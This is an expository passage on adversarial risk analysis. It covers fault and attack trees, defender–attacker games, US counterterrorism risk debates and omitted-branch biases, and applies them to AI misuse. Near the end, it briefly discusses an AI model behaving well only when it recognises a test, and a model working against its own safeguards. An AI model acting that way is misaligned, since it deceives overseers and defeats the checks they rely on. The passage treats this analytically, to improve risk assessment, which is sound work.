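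Suppose an attacker has three routes into a system, which succeed with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and can try only one. The attacker takes the best route, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.30. If the defender cuts that route to 0.05, the attacker switches to the second route, and the probability of success falls by only 0.10, to 0.20. Cutting the first route below 0.20 has no further effect unless the second route is also made harder. An analyst who treats the choice of route as fixed will miss the switch and calculate a reduction of 0.25.

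An ordinary OR gate gives another wrong answer. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496. The measure lowers that to 0.316, a gain of 0.18. For an attacker who picks one route, the gate should take the maximum instead:

P(success) = max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

Because the attacker picks the route with the higher chance of success, the value of one measure depends on the others. Cutting only the second route to 0.05 doesn't reduce the risk, because the attacker wasn't using it. Cutting only the first reduces the risk by 0.10, and cutting both reduces it by 0.20. An analyst who judged the measures one at a time would therefore reject the cut to the second route, even though it reduces the risk by a further 0.10 once the first is cut.

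Substitution also makes the routes negatively dependent, because an attacker who takes one leaves the others alone. The common-cause models from nuclear safety can't represent negative dependence.

### Searching for a shared weakness

An attacker can also choose which requests to send down a route. In the example with three safeguards, each one misses 55% of hard requests and 5% of the rest. Either the same tenth of requests is hard for all three, or each has its own hard tenth. For both cases, the table shows the chance that all three fail when requests are random and when an attacker has learned which kind of request works best.

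| | Random requests | Requests the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests are hard for all three | 1.7% | 16.6% |
| Different requests are hard for each | 0.05% | 0.14% |

Random testing understates the danger in both rows, but much more in the top one. It also understates the benefit of diverse safeguards, which look about 33 times safer in random tests but are 121 times safer against this attacker.

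Safeguards that show no dependence in testing can still fail together under attack. Suppose one request in 100,000 always defeats all three. A developer who runs 4,600 random tests has less than a 5% chance of including such a request. An attacker who finds one can share it and reuse it, making the safeguards fail together every time. The correlation between their failures therefore depends partly on who chooses the requests.

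Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the attacker has to beat every safeguard in the same attempt. If three independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten, an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. An attacker who can see which safeguard stopped each attempt, and can beat them one at a time, reusing what worked, needs about 30.

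Developers can look for shared weaknesses by hiring people to attack their systems. This is a better test than random requests, but the attackers' success rate isn't a probability of catastrophe either, because it depends on how skilled they are and how long they have.

### A dispute about terrorism

Whether a probability tree can represent opponents like these came to be debated in American counterterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model of bioterrorism, the Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The model was a long event tree, and specialists supplied a probability for each choice a terrorist might make, as though the choice were a random event.

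The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the model in 2008 and recommended against basing decisions on it until the department corrected it. The council concluded that, for problems this complex, the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The department's tree assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices without considering how much harm each would do, although terrorists pick targets and methods for the harm they expect to cause. The tree also allowed for repeated attacks, but the reviewers thought that a first attack would change every assumption and value in the model.

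Some of the council's complaints had nothing to do with adaptation. It found mathematical errors and a disease model that needed data nobody had. The department also reported only relative risks, scaled by a number it did not disclose, so readers could not see how large any risk was. The council's rejection of this model therefore does not rule out every use of probability against terrorists.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized the formula behind many such assessments. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. One objection is that the formula ignores correlations among the three. Suppose a site is well guarded in half of all weeks and badly guarded in the other half, and an attack would succeed 10% of the time in a good week and 50% in a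 bad one. Attackers can tell the difference, so the probability that they attack is 1% in a good week and 9% in a bad one. Multiplying the average threat (5%) by the average vulnerability (30%) gives a 1.5% weekly chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 2.3%.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards or engineered systems in that respect.

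Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that attackers may respond to the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. An attacker who is unsure what will work might instead try whatever the experts ranked highest, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

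Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both of these problems, so Brown and Cox's other main example matters more. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000.

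If the attacker chooses the plan more likely to succeed, the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B, and otherwise the attacker uses A. Heavy protection against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, fewer than the 576,000 saved by light protection against both. The table shows these results as expected deaths and adds an attacker who does no research, but sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

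| Attacker | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plan more likely to succeed | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Finds out first whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Sees the defences and maximizes deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |

For such cases, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is light protection against both plans. Its worst result is 144,000 deaths, compared with 300,000 for heavy protection against B.

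They also argue that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because an attacker who could research both plans perfectly would have a 28% chance of learning that neither would work, and would then presumably not attack. Attacks would be less likely, but every one would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack would rise from 60% with no research to 72%. Publishing evidence of strong defences may deter people, but this example doesn't show that informing attackers makes the defender safer.

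### Knowledge the defender lacks

Ezell objected in a letter responding to the article that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They pointed to a hypothetical record of past attacks in which the defender sees only the bottom row and the attacker knows all three rows.

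| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works about twice as often as plan A for both groups, but plan A looks four times as dangerous to the defender, only because elite attackers have rarely tried B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthened the protection against A and attackers moved to B, a larger share of attacks would succeed. Records of AI misuse could be misleading in the same way if skilled and unskilled users prefer different methods.

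Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's research, which they take to show that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than random guessing. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters. Brown and Cox's warning about accuracy scores is more convincing. Ezell had mentioned a Pentagon system meant to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that crude models relying largely on a country's recent past came close to that target, even though a model that only projects the recent past forward misses the start and end of every conflict.

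Ezell is right that an analyst can put a probability on what the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker in the two-plan example has researched plan B with probability *x*, and otherwise takes the plan more likely to succeed. Expected deaths are then 60,000 + 120,000*x* with heavy protection against B and 120,000 + 24,000*x* with light protection against both, so light protection is better if *x* is above 62.5%. But this calculation derives the attacker's choice from the attacker's options, and the analyst would have to derive it again for a different defence. If an expert instead states the probability of each choice in advance, it holds only for the defences the expert had in mind. The Bayesian network example involved a similar distinction between learning that no capability jump had occurred and preventing one.

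Brown and Cox accept more of this than their titles suggest. They say that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how analysts do it, and that analysts could use decision trees or game-theoretic models to represent what the attacker will know later.

### Letting the attacker choose

The smallest change to a fault tree is to make it an attack tree, in which the attacker's goal replaces the equipment failure at the top and the attacker chooses among the inputs of each OR gate. If the tree records costs instead of probabilities, an AND gate adds the costs of its inputs and an OR gate takes the lowest. An attack–defence tree also includes countermeasures to the steps and the attacker's possible responses to them. The analyst still has to list every route, and usually assumes that the attacker knows how well each one works.

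The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, suggests a similar repair for event trees. At each terrorist decision, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with the assumption that the terrorist chooses the branch with the highest expected damage. Natural events and the defender's actions stay random because the terrorist is uncertain about them. The department could have built this version with commercial software and kept much of its existing work.

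A defender–attacker–defender game adds the defender's decisions. The defender makes large investments that the attacker can observe, such as buying one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker then chooses the attack that does the most damage, and the defender responds with whatever is already in place. The defender looks for

min over defences *d* of max over attacks *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*)]

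where mitigation is the largest reduction in damage that the defence makes possible after the attack. The model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. According to the council, this is cautious, because an attacker with some other aim will do no more damage than the model predicts. But that holds only for attacks the model includes, and a defender who plans for a perfectly informed enemy may spend too much on routes that real attackers would never find.

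In other games the defender benefits from being unpredictable. Suppose a guard can watch only one of the three earlier routes at a time and always stops an attack there. The routes' success probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 when unguarded. If the guard always watches the first route, the attacker uses the second and succeeds with probability 0.20. If the guard watches the first route on a random 60% of days and the second on the other 40%, an attack on either route succeeds with probability 0.12, which is the best the attacker can do. This holds even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as the guard's choice each day stays secret. A company that can't review every conversation closely could choose at random which ones to examine.

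*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) argues that game theory makes strict and unrealistic assumptions. Standard games require both sides to know the structure of the game and to know that the other knows it. When each side has private information, the usual models also require both to start from the same probabilities. A game can also have several equilibria (combinations of choices that neither side would want to change alone), and the theory may not determine which one will occur.

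*Adversarial risk analysis*, by Banks, Gallego and colleagues, describes an alternative. The analyst expresses beliefs about the opponent's aims, abilities, probability estimates and way of reasoning, then solves the opponent's decision problem. Repeating this for many plausible opponents gives a probability for each action the opponent might take, which the analyst uses to choose the best defence.

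The analyst might think that 70% of attackers would find the best of the three routes after any change, 20% would keep using the first because their information is old, and 10% have the skills only for the third. Before the defender strengthens the first route's defenses, an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28. Afterwards, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.16.

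| Method | What decides the attacker's route | What the analyst must assume | Gain from improving the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree with a fixed choice | Experts' estimate | Attackers do not react to the change | 0.25 |
| Attack–defence tree | The best route in the tree | The tree lists every route, and attackers know how well each works | 0.10 |
| Defender–attacker game | The best response to visible defences | Attackers' aims are known, and they calculate well | 0.10 |
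| Adversarial risk analysis | A calculation for each plausible attacker | Probabilities for attackers' aims, knowledge and reasoning | 0.12 |

Adversarial risk analysis calculates attack probabilities as an output, as the National Research Council wanted, but it needs many judgments as inputs. Experts may know little about what attackers want or how they reason. The attacker and defender may also be trying to predict each other, and the analyst has to decide how many rounds of this reasoning to model. For AI misuse, where attackers range from bored teenagers to intelligence agencies, modeling a variety of opponents still seems more realistic than modeling a single perfect one. A game-theoretic model is better for checking whether a defence has a disastrous worst case.

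The council also recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It is a fairly cheap way to find what the defender has overlooked, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget among defences.

### Branches that nobody drew

All these methods work only with routes that someone has thought of. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree leaves out some routes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for all other problems. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition system and mischief branches, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and engine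 branches.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the three branches missing from the first short version, and 7.8% to "other". Students who saw the short version should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14.0%. They spread most of the missing branches' share over the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

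| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Their data show that the mechanics did a little better than this suggests. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still left more than half of the missing probability out of "other". In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability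 that a car would fail to start. An incomplete tree can thus lower the estimate for the top event as well as distort how probability is divided among its causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree: availability (the missing causes may not come to mind), ambiguity (it may be unclear which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important). Each would call for a different remedy. Asking for more causes before showing the tree might help with availability, while clearer labels would help with ambiguity.

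An omitted branch does more harm when an opponent is looking for it. Suppose that, besides the original three routes, there is a fourth with a success probability of 0.15 that the analyst has missed. At first the omission doesn't affect the risk estimate, because the attacker prefers the route that works with probability 0.30. The defender then follows the model and cuts the success probability of each known route to 0.05. The estimated risk falls to 0.05, but the attacker finds the fourth route, so the actual risk is 0.15.

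Omissions are especially likely with AI. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, an assumption that suits reactors better than general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. In the 2020 survey on the causes of an AI catastrophe, researchers gave a median of 20% to "other". If they made the same mistake as the students and mechanics, that figure was too low.

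### People and models as opponents

Touzet and colleagues use the term threat modeling only for risk models with an adversary who intends harm, and observe that assessments based on model capabilities often miss how such people behave. A person who wants to misuse AI can choose among developers as well as methods. Suppose someone's plan would succeed 20% of the time with one company's model and 15% of the time with a rival's. If the first company installs a filter that cuts its figure to 2%, it can truthfully report a 90% reduction, but the person switches to the rival and the risk falls only to 15%. If both companies install the filter and the person has no third option, the risk falls to 2%.

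Attackers' aims determine how far they will switch methods. Criminals who want money may move from one kind of fraud to another but have little use for a pathogen. A group that wants mass casualties might treat a biological attack and an attack on a power grid as alternatives, so better protection against one would raise the probability of the other. In a joint model, the existence of such a group is a shared driver that makes both pathways more likely, while its choice between them makes them less likely to occur together.

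Many misusers are opportunists who give up when a request fails, and even determined ones lose time and risk being exposed when they change plans. Safeguards can therefore prevent a lot of harm even if someone could get around them. Capable AI may weaken this protection by making it easier to search for another route. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing cyber risk frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems that attack by themselves.

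An AI system under test may not be an opponent, but it might still behave differently when it recognizes a test, either because it has a hidden aim or because training has taught it that tests look a certain way. The statistical problem is the same in both cases. If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the data would normally support a failure rate below 1%. But if the model recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 tests are informative, and the developer may not know which ones. Those 30 tests only support a failure rate below about 10%.

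A model's safeguards may also fail together because the model works against them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model does this, and that such a model would defeat all three of its safeguards half the time. Otherwise the safeguards fail independently, and all three fail 0.1% of the time. The overall chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 2.6%, and about 96% of that comes from the case where the model works against them. An analyst should give that case its own node in the network, because evidence about one safeguard's average failure rate provides very little information about it.

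People who are not opponents also adapt to safeguards. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. Users who trust an AI system because it has safeguards might similarly stop checking its work.

### Where fault trees remain useful

Many causes of an AI catastrophe involve no opponent. Power supplies fail, engineers misconfigure sandboxes, and alerts go to people who have left the company. Fault trees work as well for these failures as they do for pump failures, provided the analyst includes causes that several failures share.

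Event trees also help with the parts of an attack that the attacker doesn't control. Once someone has released a pathogen, an event tree can follow detection, treatment and spread, and its results can serve as the damage figures in a game-theoretic model. The National Research Council recommended using other models alongside event trees. It noted that event trees can combine expert opinion, equations and simulations, and can show where uncertainty is high or new spending would help most.

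Cut sets are also useful against opponents, because they can identify safeguards that an attacker can't go around, such as monitoring at the imaginary developer. Brown and Cox favour resilience for a similar reason. Spare capacity and fast recovery limit the damage whichever target the attacker picks.

An analyst can test how much adaptation matters by valuing each measure twice, first assuming that attackers never switch routes and then that they always do. In the three-route example, cutting the best route's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.05 lowers the attackers' overall chance by 0.25 if none of them switch and by 0.10 if they all do. Halving the chance of success on all three routes would lower it by 0.15 in both cases. The broader measure is better if more than two thirds of attackers would switch, so the analyst only needs to estimate whether the share is above or below that level.
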